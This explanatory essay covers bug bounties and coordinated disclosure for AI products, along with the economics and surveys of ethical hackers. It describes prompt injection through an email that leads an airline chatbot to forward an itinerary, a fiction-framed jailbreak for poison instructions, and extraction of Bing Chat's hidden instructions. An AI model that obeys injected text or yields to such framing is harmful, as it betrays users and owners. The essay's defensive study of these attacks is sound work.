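# Ethical Hackers and the Crowdsourced Search for Flaws in AI Systems

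## How outside hackers report flaws, and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

An ethical hacker looks for security flaws in other people's systems, with permission or at least in good faith, and reports them to the owner. Many work independently of the companies whose products they test and earn money through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Netscape offered an early bug bounty in 1995 for a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Google, Microsoft and Facebook later set up their own programmes, and bounty platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and YesWeHack now run programmes for clients and supply the hackers. Since about 2023 these hackers have also been testing AI products, including chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and agents, which let such a model act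 through tools such as email or a browser.

The procedure for reporting flaws developed around ordinary software. It suits failures that someone at the company can reproduce and an engineer can then fix at the source. With AI systems, one of these steps is often impossible, and sometimes people cannot even agree that the system failed.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose an airline's website has a chatbot that answers questions and changes bookings, and a hacker named Ines wants to test it. She first checks the scope of the airline's disclosure programme, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, advises companies to set the scope as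 wide as they can, since criminals ignore its limits anyway. It suggests limiting testers' conduct instead, by banning them from planting malware, copying or deleting data, knocking a service offline or tricking staff. It also recommends a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

Ines notices that each of her saved chats has a number in its web address. She changes one digit and sees a stranger's conversation, which includes a passport number. She has to stop there, because the rules let her intrude only as far as she needs to confirm the flaw. So she opens two accounts of her own and uses them to prove that each can read the other's chats. Her report gives the steps, the evidence and a short explanation of what an attacker could do.

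The airline uses a bounty platform, so the report goes there first for triage. Someone checks that the flaw is real, new and serious before an engineer spends time on it. According to *Submission states & close reasons*, from the Belgian platform Intigriti, triage staff try to reproduce the flaw, check whether it is in scope, and either forward the report or close it. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a triager who cannot reproduce the failure asks for more information, and the report closes automatically if it stays in that state for more than 30 days. The client then reviews the report again. *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page for security staff at the software company GitLab, tells them to "trust but verify" the platform's judgement.

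Ines could still earn nothing if another hacker or the airline's own staff found the flaw first, because programmes generally pay only the first person to report it. HackerOne also lets a client mark several reports as duplicates when a single fix would resolve them all, a rule that is awkward to apply to language models.

Her report is new, so GitLab's staff rate its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it would do. They then copy the report into the engineers' tracker with a due date. The bounty usually rises with the severity. On HackerOne, a resolved report also adds seven points to the hacker's reputation, while a report with no reproducible flaw subtracts five and spam subtracts ten.

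The fix is a few lines of code that check whether the person requesting a conversation owns it. CISA advises companies to let the finder test the fix and to search the rest of the product for the same mistake. Ines tries to exploit the flaw again and fails, and the report is marked "resolved", which on HackerOne means that nobody should still be able to reproduce the flaw. She and the airline then agree on a publication date. CISA warns against a long wait, since someone malicious may find the same flaw independently. If the flaw had been in software that customers install, the supplier would also give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of known vulnerabilities. The fix would then protect nobody until customers applied it. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC coordination centre, treats that deployment as a separate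 phase.

### Who may test, and what the money buys

Ines worked under a bug bounty, which is open to anyone or, if the programme is private, to people the company invites. The company pays participants only for valid reports, however long they spend searching. A vulnerability disclosure programme follows much the same procedure and is open to the same people, but it promises no payment; CISA treats it as the foundation and a bounty as an optional addition. For a penetration test, the company contracts testers of its choice, agrees targets and dates with them, and pays for their time and written findings whether or not they break in. In a public competition, the organisers open a chosen target to entrants for a set period and award prizes under published scoring rules.

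Unlike a penetration test, a bounty programme usually comes with no record of the hours spent searching, so few reports may mean either that the product has few flaws or that few people looked.

### Three kinds of flaw in one chatbot

The flaw in the web address arose because the airline's server didn't check who was requesting a conversation. The 

server would have had the same flaw if human clerks, rather than a language model, had typed the replies. AI products contain accounts, databases and payment pages like other websites, and ordinary software bugs occur in all of them.

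Now suppose the chatbot can read a customer's email to look for booking details. An attacker emails the customer instructions meant for the chatbot. When the customer next asks for help, the chatbot reads them and forwards the itinerary to the attacker. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user or owner. The attacker can also type the text in directly. Bugcrowd's *OWASP top 10 security threats facing AI systems* reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, did this to Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 and extracted its hidden instructions, and that Marvin von Hagen did the same days later.

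Safety failures are another kind of flaw. Ines asks the airline's chatbot how to make a poison, and it refuses, as its developer trained it to. She then recasts the request as part of a story, and it answers. Getting around the chatbot's training this way is called a jailbreak. Ines is both the user and the attacker, and any victims are outside the system. She has not broken into an account or read anyone's data. Safety failures also happen without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives a worried passenger dangerous medical advice or treats customers worse because of their surnames.

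Some cases fit more than one of these categories. For example, a language model may include code in its reply, and the customer's browser may then run it. The attacker might need prompt injection to make the model write the code, but the web page also has a flaw, because it lets the code run. Engineers have long known how to prevent this, by treating the model's output as untrusted, like anything a stranger types into a form.

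Where a report should go depends on how the flaw is classified. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI took reports of security flaws through a form on Bugcrowd and reports of harmful content through its own form. Google also directed reports of content violations to a channel outside its bounty programme. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know which channel to use for which flaw, or that some of the channels existed. An attack on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to file with each company. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

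### Repeating and repairing a model's failure

Ines's web-address bug appears every time anyone tries it. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmful reply on one try and a refusal on the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on one try in twenty. If the tries are independent, a triager who repeats it n times sees it succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Ten tries give only a 40 percent chance, so a triager who stops there is more likely than not to close a true report as impossible to reproduce. Reaching 90 percent takes 45 tries. Checking a repair takes even more. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate has dropped below one in a hundred, the tester needs about 300 clean tries in a row.

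The triager also has to test the same version of the system as the finder. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version and mode of a model failed, because the public may use several, through a website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

The airline's engineers could fix the web-address bug by adding one check. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, because the model receives the airline's instructions, the customer's question and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts the model should follow. Engineers can train the model further or filter out known attacks, which makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't rule them out. They can also restrict what the chatbot can do once an attack succeeds, though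 this leaves the model just as vulnerable.

This makes it hard for a bounty programme to count flaws. Suppose twenty hackers each submit a different wording that makes the chatbot forward an itinerary. If one fix would stop all twenty, nineteen of the reports are duplicates under HackerOne's rule. But if the fix stops only eighteen, the other two bypass it, and HackerOne requires a new report for any bypass. The number of flaws, and of bounties, then depends on how many wordings the fix stops.

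Whether an AI system has a flaw depends on the policy that applies to it. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. (They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.) The same reply can therefore be a flaw in a children's homework helper and correct behaviour in a reference tool for pharmacists. A developer can also remove a flaw by changing the policy. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting on OLMo, an unusually open language model. During the trial, the team rewrote the model's documentation to rule out legal advice, a use behind two recorded AI incidents. The model gave the same answers afterwards, so whether the change counts as a repair depends largely on whether users read the documentation.

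### The OWASP list

The best-known catalogue of these problems comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that has long published a top ten of web application risks. OWASP released its first Top 10 for large language model applications in August 2023, announced the 2025 edition in November 2024 and published another in August 2026. The ranks below come from OWASP (2023) for the first edition, Bugcrowd for the 2025 edition and, for the latest, SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP.

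| Risk, under its latest name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
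| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

The 2025 revision followed changes in how companies build these products. OWASP (2024) added an entry for weaknesses in the document stores that many chatbots search before they answer. It added another for leaked system prompts, the developer's hidden instructions, after real cases showed that developers could not rely on keeping them secret. It also widened denial of service to include attacks that only run up the owner's computing bill. The 2026 edition kept all ten entries and reordered eight of them. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from eighth place to third as companies turned chatbots into agents.

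Until the 2026 edition, the rankings were based on expert opinion. Contributors to the 2025 list brainstormed and voted, and OWASP (2026) then tested their judgement against thousands of recorded incidents. Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project, but its contributors are varied enough that it is hard to see any one firm's interest in the rankings. For outside hackers, the list is most useful as a guide to where to look for flaws in an application. It is less helpful for safety failures because it has no separate entry for harmful content, and the closest entry is misinformation.

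### Where the idea of paying for AI flaws came from

The proposal to extend bounties to AI predates today's chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed "AI-specific exploit bounties" in an appendix of questions for further research. They asked whether existing bounties would come to cover attacks such as slightly altered images that make a classifier misread what it sees, and whether anyone should press AI companies to offer such bounties. They also asked whether a government or charity could pay where no vendor would, as with free software that a university maintains. Other questions were what would count as a patch for an AI system, and whether people should simply presume such systems vulnerable, which would make it pointless to report each new weakness in private.

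Two years later, a larger group with the same lead authors recommended the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which urged developers to pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them, so the work had fallen largely to journalists and civil society groups. A developer would need to decide how much to pay for flaws of different severity, how to judge submissions, when to disclose the flaws and how to handle repairs.

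Brundage and colleagues conceded that the analogy between AI flaws and security bugs was imperfect. They suggested paying for some reports of flaws that nobody can yet fix, because an accurate account of a flaw is still useful to users. That argument holds up well for jailbreaks, which may never be completely fixed, though how much a company should pay for knowledge it cannot act on remains unclear. They also warned that badly specified bounties could draw talent into the wrong work, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance about any system.

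## Why many independent searchers might find what a staff team misses

The usual argument for bug bounties rests on software developer Eric Raymond's remark about open-source code that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A flaw that one person overlooks may be obvious to someone with different experience. How far this holds depends on how many people search, how likely each is to notice the flaw, and whether they all tend to miss the same things.

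### The chance that someone finds a flaw

Suppose n people search a product, and each has probability p of finding a particular flaw. If their searches are independent, so that one person's failure does not make another's more likely, the chance that everyone misses the flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the airline with the chatbot has five security staff, each with a 10 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. The team finds it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A hundred outsiders also search, each with only a 2 percent chance because they have less time and cannot read the source code. But the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The airline would need about 19 staff to do as well.

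Real hackers differ in skill, but this changes the result less than one might expect. If ten of the hundred each have an 11 percent chance of finding the flaw and the other ninety each have a 1 percent chance, the average is still 2 percent, and the crowd still finds the flaw about 87 percent of the time. But who leaves now matters a great deal. Losing the ten experts lowers the crowd's chance to 60 percent, while losing ten of the others lowers it by about one percentage point.

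Independence is a much stronger assumption. Suppose all hundred outsiders rely on one scanning tool that cannot detect a share b of flaws. The chance that someone finds a randomly chosen flaw is then (1 − b)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]. With b = 0.4, the crowd's chance drops from 87 percent to about 52 percent, and adding more users of the tool cannot raise it above 60 percent. A hundred more users would raise it to 59 percent, while adding just ten people who work without the tool instead would raise it to 61 percent.

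The members of a staff team may share a blind spot even if they use different tools. If they all believe that a certain database can't be reached from outside, none of them will test it, and hiring another person who learns the same belief won't help. Outsiders are probably useful more because they don't share the team's assumptions than because there are many of them.

### Why newcomers find more than regulars

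Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested Raymond's remark using bounties from 35 public HackerOne programmes over roughly the platform's first two years. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of hackers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hackers had about 2.1 times as many finds.

That is more than the simple model predicts. With a fixed stock of flaws, each extra searcher should add less than the one before, because others will already have found some of the same flaws. The most likely reason for the difference is that Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes. A large, buggy product attracts more hackers and also has more flaws to find, so a company cannot use the exponent to predict what would happen if it doubled its own crowd.

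Maillart and colleagues found that hackers did better by moving to new programmes than by staying in one. Within one programme, the frequency of a hacker's k-th find fell as k^−1.85 while the hacker's cumulative reward grew only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff shrank as k^−0.45. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing, in which each tester's mix of skills and habits exposes some bugs quickly, and further finds then become much harder. They advise companies to concentrate on recruiting people who have never tested the product, and to put this ahead of keeping those who have done well.

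Programmes also slow down as a whole. Finds fell after launch roughly as time to the power −0.4, so by week 32 a typical programme produced a quarter of its first week's finds. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found a similar decline in HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included private programmes and more than 50,000 valid reports. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap when the median programme received four. They could not measure scope, though, and a company may partly offset the decline by adding new products to its programme.

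Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when other companies launched programmes, but Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect. Sridhar and Ng point out that the causation in the earlier analysis could run backwards, since companies may join a platform because its existing clients are getting many reports. They therefore predicted the number of new programmes from the number of data breaches publicly reported in the preceding months, reasoning that breaches push companies to sign up without directly changing how many bugs hackers report. Their method deals with the problem more carefully, but Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that new clients do not take hackers away from old ones.

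### What a higher bounty buys

If more searchers help, a company might try to attract them with higher bounties. Sridhar and Ng estimated that the median price elasticity of hackers' valid reports was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10 percent rise in bounties brought only 1 to 2 percent more reports. They concluded that reputation, experience and altruism motivate hackers more than pay does, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties too. They acknowledge that the true elasticity is probably higher, because they had no measure of how serious each bug was. Serious bugs earn higher bounties but take longer to find, which makes high bounties look less effective than they are.

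In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google, compared the months before and after the increase, using 957 bugs that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024. The overall elasticity was 0.206, close to Sridhar and Ng's upper figure.

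People greatly changed what they looked for, which the average does not show. Finds in the most sensitive systems rose from one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of 7.24. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 2.20 to 32.44, because there were so few of these bugs to begin with. For reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good, the estimate was 2.16, with an interval from 0.70 to 9.00. The number of bugs of any type did not change significantly in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. However, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may account for some of the later finds.

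Roughly as many newcomers joined each month after the rewards rose as before, but a small group among them was unusually productive. Hackers who already knew the programme also shifted towards the best-paid bugs. A company would therefore probably waste money by raising every bounty by the same percentage, but a large increase for the flaws it fears most may be worth the expense. Google's fame and budget may have helped, so a less well-known company could see a weaker response.

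### Duplicates and the race to be first

In the example above, an average of two of the 100 outsiders find each flaw, but the company pays only the first to report it. Over many such flaws, about 43 percent of valid reports earn money. If the crowd doubles to 200 people, the chance that someone finds the flaw rises from 87 to 98 percent, but the share of valid reports that earn money falls to about 25 percent because the extra people mostly find what others have already found.

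The number of hackers on Bugcrowd rose suddenly when the Covid-19 pandemic left many people with time to spare. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues studied this in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, and described the results in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. They compared March to May 2020 with the same months in other years between 2017 and 2021. Companies opened only slightly more programmes in 2020, so most of the additional valid reports were duplicates. A valid report had slightly more than a one in three chance of payment in 2019 and 2021, but only one in six in 2020. The economists calculate that if companies had opened enough new programmes to keep the odds at their usual level, hackers would have been paid for more than twice as many finds.

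Poor odds may also discourage people from trying. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, built a mathematical model of this race, without data, in which n expert ethical hackers compete with m malicious ones to find a severe flaw. Each ethical hacker chooses an effort of

K(r + B) / [c(n + m)],

where K is the chance that the product still contains a severe flaw, r is the value of the reputation gained by finding it, B is the bounty and c reflects the cost of effort. A higher bounty raises effort and more rivals lower it. With ten malicious hackers, going from 10 to 40 ethical ones cuts each person's effort by 60 percent, though the group's total effort still rises by 60 percent. The same discouragement would weaken the simple search model. If doubling the crowd to 200 halved each person's chance of success to 1 percent, the chance that anyone found the flaw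 would stay at 87 percent.

Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a company should invite fewer ethical hackers than the number of malicious ones it expects. But in their model, somebody always finds a severe flaw if one exists, and the number of hackers affects only who finds it first. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit that Raymond had in mind, and its advice to keep the group small doesn't apply where a flaw might otherwise go undiscovered. Their other main result, more worrying for customers, is that a company with a bounty programme releases its software earlier and with more flaws, because it expects outsiders to find some of them afterwards.

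### The cost of reading the reports

Every report takes someone's time, even if it is wrong. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, analysed more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021. Only 18.5 percent of submissions to paying programmes earned any money. The rest included duplicates and reports rejected during triage.

Many companies limit this work by inviting selected hackers to a private programme. On average, submissions to private programmes were more likely than those to public ones to describe a new flaw, and less likely to be duplicates or to be rejected. Zrahia and colleagues also followed 86 programmes that went from private to public. Participation jumped and then fell, but it remained higher than in comparable programmes that stayed private. This fits the advice to keep bringing in newcomers, and suggests that a company might start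 with a small group and open the programme once that group finds fewer flaws.

The records also show that the hundred most active users sent in nearly 23 percent of submissions and earned 44 percent of the rewards. This is compatible with Maillart and colleagues' finding that each person finds a limited number of bugs in a programme, because a skilled hacker can work on many programmes. But it makes a platform's number of registered hackers a poor measure of how many capable people will look at any one product.

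Sridhar and Ng cite an estimate that the average public bounty programme cost $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain, and turned up 156 distinct vulnerabilities. The estimate left out the platform's subscription fee and the cost of sorting through reports. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but around ten times as many invalid reports, so these omissions matter most for public programmes.

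*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Management Science*, includes this burden in its model. Staff who check bad reports have less time to look for flaws themselves, which offsets part of what the crowd adds. The paper also separates hackers who might otherwise attack the company from those who never would. Paying a hacker who might attack can prevent the attack. Paying the others adds to the search, but if they are numerous and not very good, the bounties may cost the company more than they save, even if the larger crowd makes the product safer.

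### When the target is an AI model

These studies mostly concern ordinary software, where a person either finds a bug or doesn't. With a language model, countless inputs can expose the same weakness.

Suppose 10,000 wordings would make the airline's chatbot reveal a customer's booking, and each tester has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any particular one. A single tester then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and five staff together have a 99 percent chance, so the airline hardly needs a crowd to learn that the weakness exists. But a hundred testers together would find only about 100 of the wordings, or 1 percent. If the engineers block only the reported wordings, attackers can still use the other 9,900.

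The value of a diverse crowd depends on whether repairs generalise. Training the model on 100 varied examples may also stop most of the wordings that nobody reported, in which case the crowd is valuable because it supplies the variety. But if the training stops little beyond the examples themselves, paying for more of them adds almost no protection. A slowdown in reports doesn't show that a repair has generalised, since hackers may only have grown bored or the bounty may no longer cover their time.

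The case for outsiders is stronger where the staff lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous dose in a fluent answer that every security engineer in the company would miss. For that flaw, p is close to zero for each member of staff, and adding more such staff does not raise it. Longpre and colleagues similarly say that developers cannot anticipate every setting in which people will use a general-purpose system.

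One attack may work on several companies' models, so people testing different products may be searching for the same flaw. Together they form a larger crowd than any one company's programme. A company benefits from this only if the finding reaches it. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 reporting channels they examined had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations.

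### Shared AI models and shared blind spots

Hackers now use AI models to search for flaws, which again raises the problem of everyone using the same tools. Sprague (2026), the chief executive of HackerOne, which sells access to independent hackers, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who rely on the same few models will share the same blind spots, and that capable attackers will look for them. On this view, running one model a hundred times produces variations of one kind of search, while thousands of people start from different places.

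The search model shows how this could happen even if AI makes every hacker better. Suppose a tool raises hackers' chance of finding a flaw it can detect from 2 to 5 percent, but leaves them no chance of finding the other 40 percent of flaws. Each hacker's average chance rises to 3 percent, so everyone has a reason to switch. Yet the chance that a crowd of a hundred finds a random flaw falls from 87 to about 60 percent. With these numbers, the crowd does better with the tool only if b, the share of flaws the tool misses, is less than about 13 percent. New models may reduce b.

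But paying only the first finder gives hackers some reason to search differently from the crowd, if they can tell that the crowd is missing something. Once everyone uses the tool, each hacker can expect to win about 0.006 bounties per flaw. Someone who works without it has no competition for the hidden 40 percent of flaws and can expect to win at least 0.008. Sprague reports that easy finds are paying less while people who do what the models can't are pulling ahead, which would fit this explanation.

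Sprague's main figure is weaker evidence that people find flaws the models miss. Hackers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. But payments could also have risen because more companies joined, bounties went up, or hackers found more bugs by using those models.

Academic work on earlier bounties partly supports each side. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that people differ in what they can find, which is half of Sprague's argument. But shared tools are not new. Sridhar and Ng note that hackers already used off-the-shelf scanners, which found the simple bugs at almost no cost, and older programmes still received valid reports after those bugs had gone. People using the same tool may still search differently if they do much of the work themselves. Both datasets end before hackers had today's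 AI models, so they cannot show how much of the work people now do themselves.

Ordinary bounty records would be a poor guide to b, because a flaw that everybody misses produces no report. A company might try to estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two groups of hackers, the way biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, of which a shared AI model can detect 60, and each group finds 30 of those 60 at random. About 15 flaws will appear on both lists, and the standard estimate of the total is 30 × 30 ÷ 15, or 60. Since the groups found about 45 flaws between them, the company would conclude that 15 remain, when the real number is 55. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in a product, give some hackers the same model, others different models and the rest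 none, and compare which flaws each group misses.

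## Surveys of how hackers expect to use and attack generative AI

The danger of shared blind spots depends on how many hackers use AI models and how much of their work they hand over. Most figures on this come from the bounty platforms, which survey their users and publish the results in annual reports. HackerOne asked about generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) in the summer of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It has asked similar questions since, so readers can compare what hackers planned with what they later reported doing.

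### What hackers planned in 2023

For its *2023 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, HackerOne surveyed 2,384 hackers who had been active on its platform in the previous 30 days. Fifty-three percent were using generative AI in some way, though only 14 percent called it a significant tool. Sixty-one percent intended to use and develop hacking tools that employed generative AI. Sixty-six percent said they used it or would use it to write better reports, and 53 percent expected to write code with it. A third hoped it would reduce language barriers.

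Many also planned to attack AI systems. Sixty-two percent meant to specialise in OWASP's top ten risks for large language models, and 55 percent said that generative AI tools would become a major target for them in the coming years. The second figure refers to hackers targeting AI tools, not to criminals using AI to attack companies.

The 62 percent figure was a weak guide to what hackers would actually do. HackerOne ran the survey from 25 July to 17 August, and OWASP released its list in August. The earliest respondents were promising to specialise in a list that OWASP had not yet formally released, and nobody had had more than a few weeks to study it. "Specialise" was also vague. The list included the careless handling of a model's output, which web hackers already knew how to test for, so some of them could have kept the promise by doing their usual work on websites that had a chatbot.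 At the time, only 7 percent of respondents specialised in AI tools, while 98 percent hacked websites.

HackerOne also asked hackers to rank their worries about generative AI. Criminal use was the top worry for 28 percent, disinformation for 22 percent and an increase in insecure code for 18 percent. A graphic in the report presents the 28 percent as the share "concerned about criminal exploitation of AI", but many of the other 72 percent may also have been concerned and ranked it second.

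Forty-three percent of respondents thought generative AI would lead to more vulnerabilities in code, and 38 percent thought it would lead to fewer. It is still unclear who was right. YesWeHack (2026) cites research by the security company Veracode that found security flaws in 45 percent of AI-generated code, but that figure means little unless we know how often programmers make the same mistakes without AI. Counting reported flaws doesn't answer the question either, because hackers with AI tools may find more flaws in code that is no worse than before.

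### How the plans turned out

Two years later, for its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), HackerOne surveyed 1,825 researchers who had each submitted at least one valid report since June 2024. Several of the survey's questions roughly match the plans hackers reported in 2023.

| What hackers said in 2023 | Share | Nearest answer in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or will use generative AI to write better reports | 66% | Use AI for report writing | 69% |
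| Will use it to write code | 53% | Use AI to write or refine exploit code | 47% |
| Plan to use and develop hacking tools that employ it | 61% | Build or use an automated AI agent | 23% |
| Plan to specialise in the OWASP list for language models | 62% | Focus on AI systems | 19% |
| Expect generative AI tools to become a major target for them | 55% | Test AI assets as part of their work | 41% |

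Far fewer hackers had turned to AI systems than had planned to. The share who focused on them was 7 percent in 2023, about 9 percent in 2024 and 19 percent in 2025. HackerOne correctly reported that the share doubled from 2024 to 2025, but it was still less than a third of the 62 percent who had planned to specialise.

The 41 percent who tested AI assets are a wider group. It includes people who try a few prompts on a shop's chatbot while testing the rest of the site, and who would be unlikely to call AI a focus. If hackers meant this sort of occasional testing by a "major target", the 55 percent was a fairly good forecast. The 2023 questions also set no deadline, so some of the plans may have taken longer.

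In 2025, 39 percent of hackers surveyed cited limited access to AI training or resources as an obstacle, and 33 percent cited a lack of practical experience in AI security. Hackers also needed somewhere to practise, and in 2023 even keen ones had few places to earn money by testing AI systems. The number of HackerOne programmes that had AI in scope, or had received a valid report about it, nearly quadrupled in the year to June 2025.

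Hackers' plans to use AI may have been more accurate, at least for writing reports, but the figures are hard to compare. In 2023, 66 percent planned to use AI for this, and 69 percent later reported doing so. HackerOne calculated each percentage from the people who answered that question, and only 67 percent used AI or automation tools to speed up their work at all. Hackers who didn't use AI probably skipped the question about what they used it for. If only the 67 percent answered it, about 46 percent of all respondents (0.67 × 0.69) wrote reports with AI, which would be well below the 2023 figure.

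The same correction would reduce the share with an automated agent from 23 to about 15 percent. But hackers who had planned to "use and develop" AI tools may have meant something simpler than an agent. In 2025, 36 percent used Burp AI, an add-on to a popular program for testing websites, and 23 percent had written their own small command-line programs for sending tasks to a model. These figures date from July and August, and agents have improved so much since then that the 23 percent figure for agents is probably out of date.

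### Harder bugs in 2026

HackerOne (2026) surveyed 408 active researchers in the summer of 2026. Zorz (2026) quotes Sprague on some of their answers in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. Eighty-five percent were building their AI skills, up from 58 percent in 2025. Building AI skills can mean learning to attack AI systems or to work with them, so the rise doesn't show how many more people now test chatbots.

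Sixty-eight percent said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. This fits Sprague's argument that easy finds are losing their value, although it relies on hackers' own account of why they moved. Seventy-two percent named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. These are mistakes in how a business process works, such as a refund procedure that lets a customer claim the same money twice. In 2025, 58 percent of respondents had picked them as a type of flaw that AI tools were worst at finding, the highest share for any type.

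So hackers seem to be moving to where they think AI is weakest, but they may not earn more there. In HackerOne's records for the year to June 2025, valid reports of business logic errors rose by 19 percent while total rewards for them fell by 5 percent, so the average reward per report dropped by about a fifth. If two-thirds of the crowd now look for the same harder bugs, they will also start to duplicate one another's finds.

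### How many hackers use AI, and for what

In Bugcrowd's surveys, the share of hackers using generative AI rose less than their earlier plans implied. For *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023* (2023), Bugcrowd surveyed 1,000 of its users. Sixty-four percent already used generative AI in their hacking, 30 percent planned to start and 6 percent did neither. If everyone who planned to start had done so, use would have reached 94 percent. The share was 77 percent in *ITMOAH 2024* (2024) and 82 percent for 2025 in *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026).

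Hackers' use of AI also fell short of their expectations, but by much less than their attacks on it did. A hacker can try a chatbot in an afternoon, often for free. Learning to break one well enough to earn money takes far longer, and hackers who already make a living finding flaws in websites have to give up some of that income to do it.

YesWeHack found even wider use, with 91 percent of the 245 hackers it surveyed using AI tools in at least one stage of their work. It also reports that 93 percent had seen benefits such as finding bugs faster. That figure is probably a share of the AI users, since more people can hardly have benefited from AI than used it. It would then be about 85 percent of everyone surveyed.

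In surveys from 2025 and early 2026, the share of hackers using AI was 67 percent on HackerOne, 82 percent on Bugcrowd and 91 percent on YesWeHack. This 24-point spread is larger than Bugcrowd's increase since 2023. Differences in wording probably explain part of it. HackerOne's figure concerned tools that speed up reconnaissance and testing and cut repetitive tasks, while YesWeHack's covered the use of AI in "at least one stage", which could include asking a chatbot to tidy up one paragraph of a report. The surveys support the conclusion that most hackers use AI, but they are not precise enough to establish whether the share is two-thirds or nine-tenths.

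What hackers use AI for matters more to the question of shared blind spots than how many use it. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Bugcrowd's respondents who used AI to automate tasks rose from 50 to 61 percent, and the share who used it to analyse data rose from 48 to 62 percent. The share who used it to identify vulnerabilities rose only from 36 to 38 percent. Bugcrowd observed in 2024 that most hackers gave AI basic jobs such as querying data and drafting reports. By 2025 the most common use was to learn faster, for instance by asking a model to explain an unfamiliar framework or error message.

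Hackers who use AI only for routine tasks still decide for themselves where to look for flaws, but more than a third already used it to search for them. Most of them probably relied on the same few models. In 2023, 98 percent of those who used or planned to use chatbots for hacking named ChatGPT, while Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat were each named by 40 percent. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, the most popular web-based model still reached 89 percent.

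### Whether hackers think AI will beat them

Bugcrowd has also asked whether AI outperforms hackers. Twenty-one percent thought so in 2023, 22 percent in 2024 and 27 percent in 2025. In 2023 another 34 percent expected it to happen within five years, and 45 percent thought it never would.

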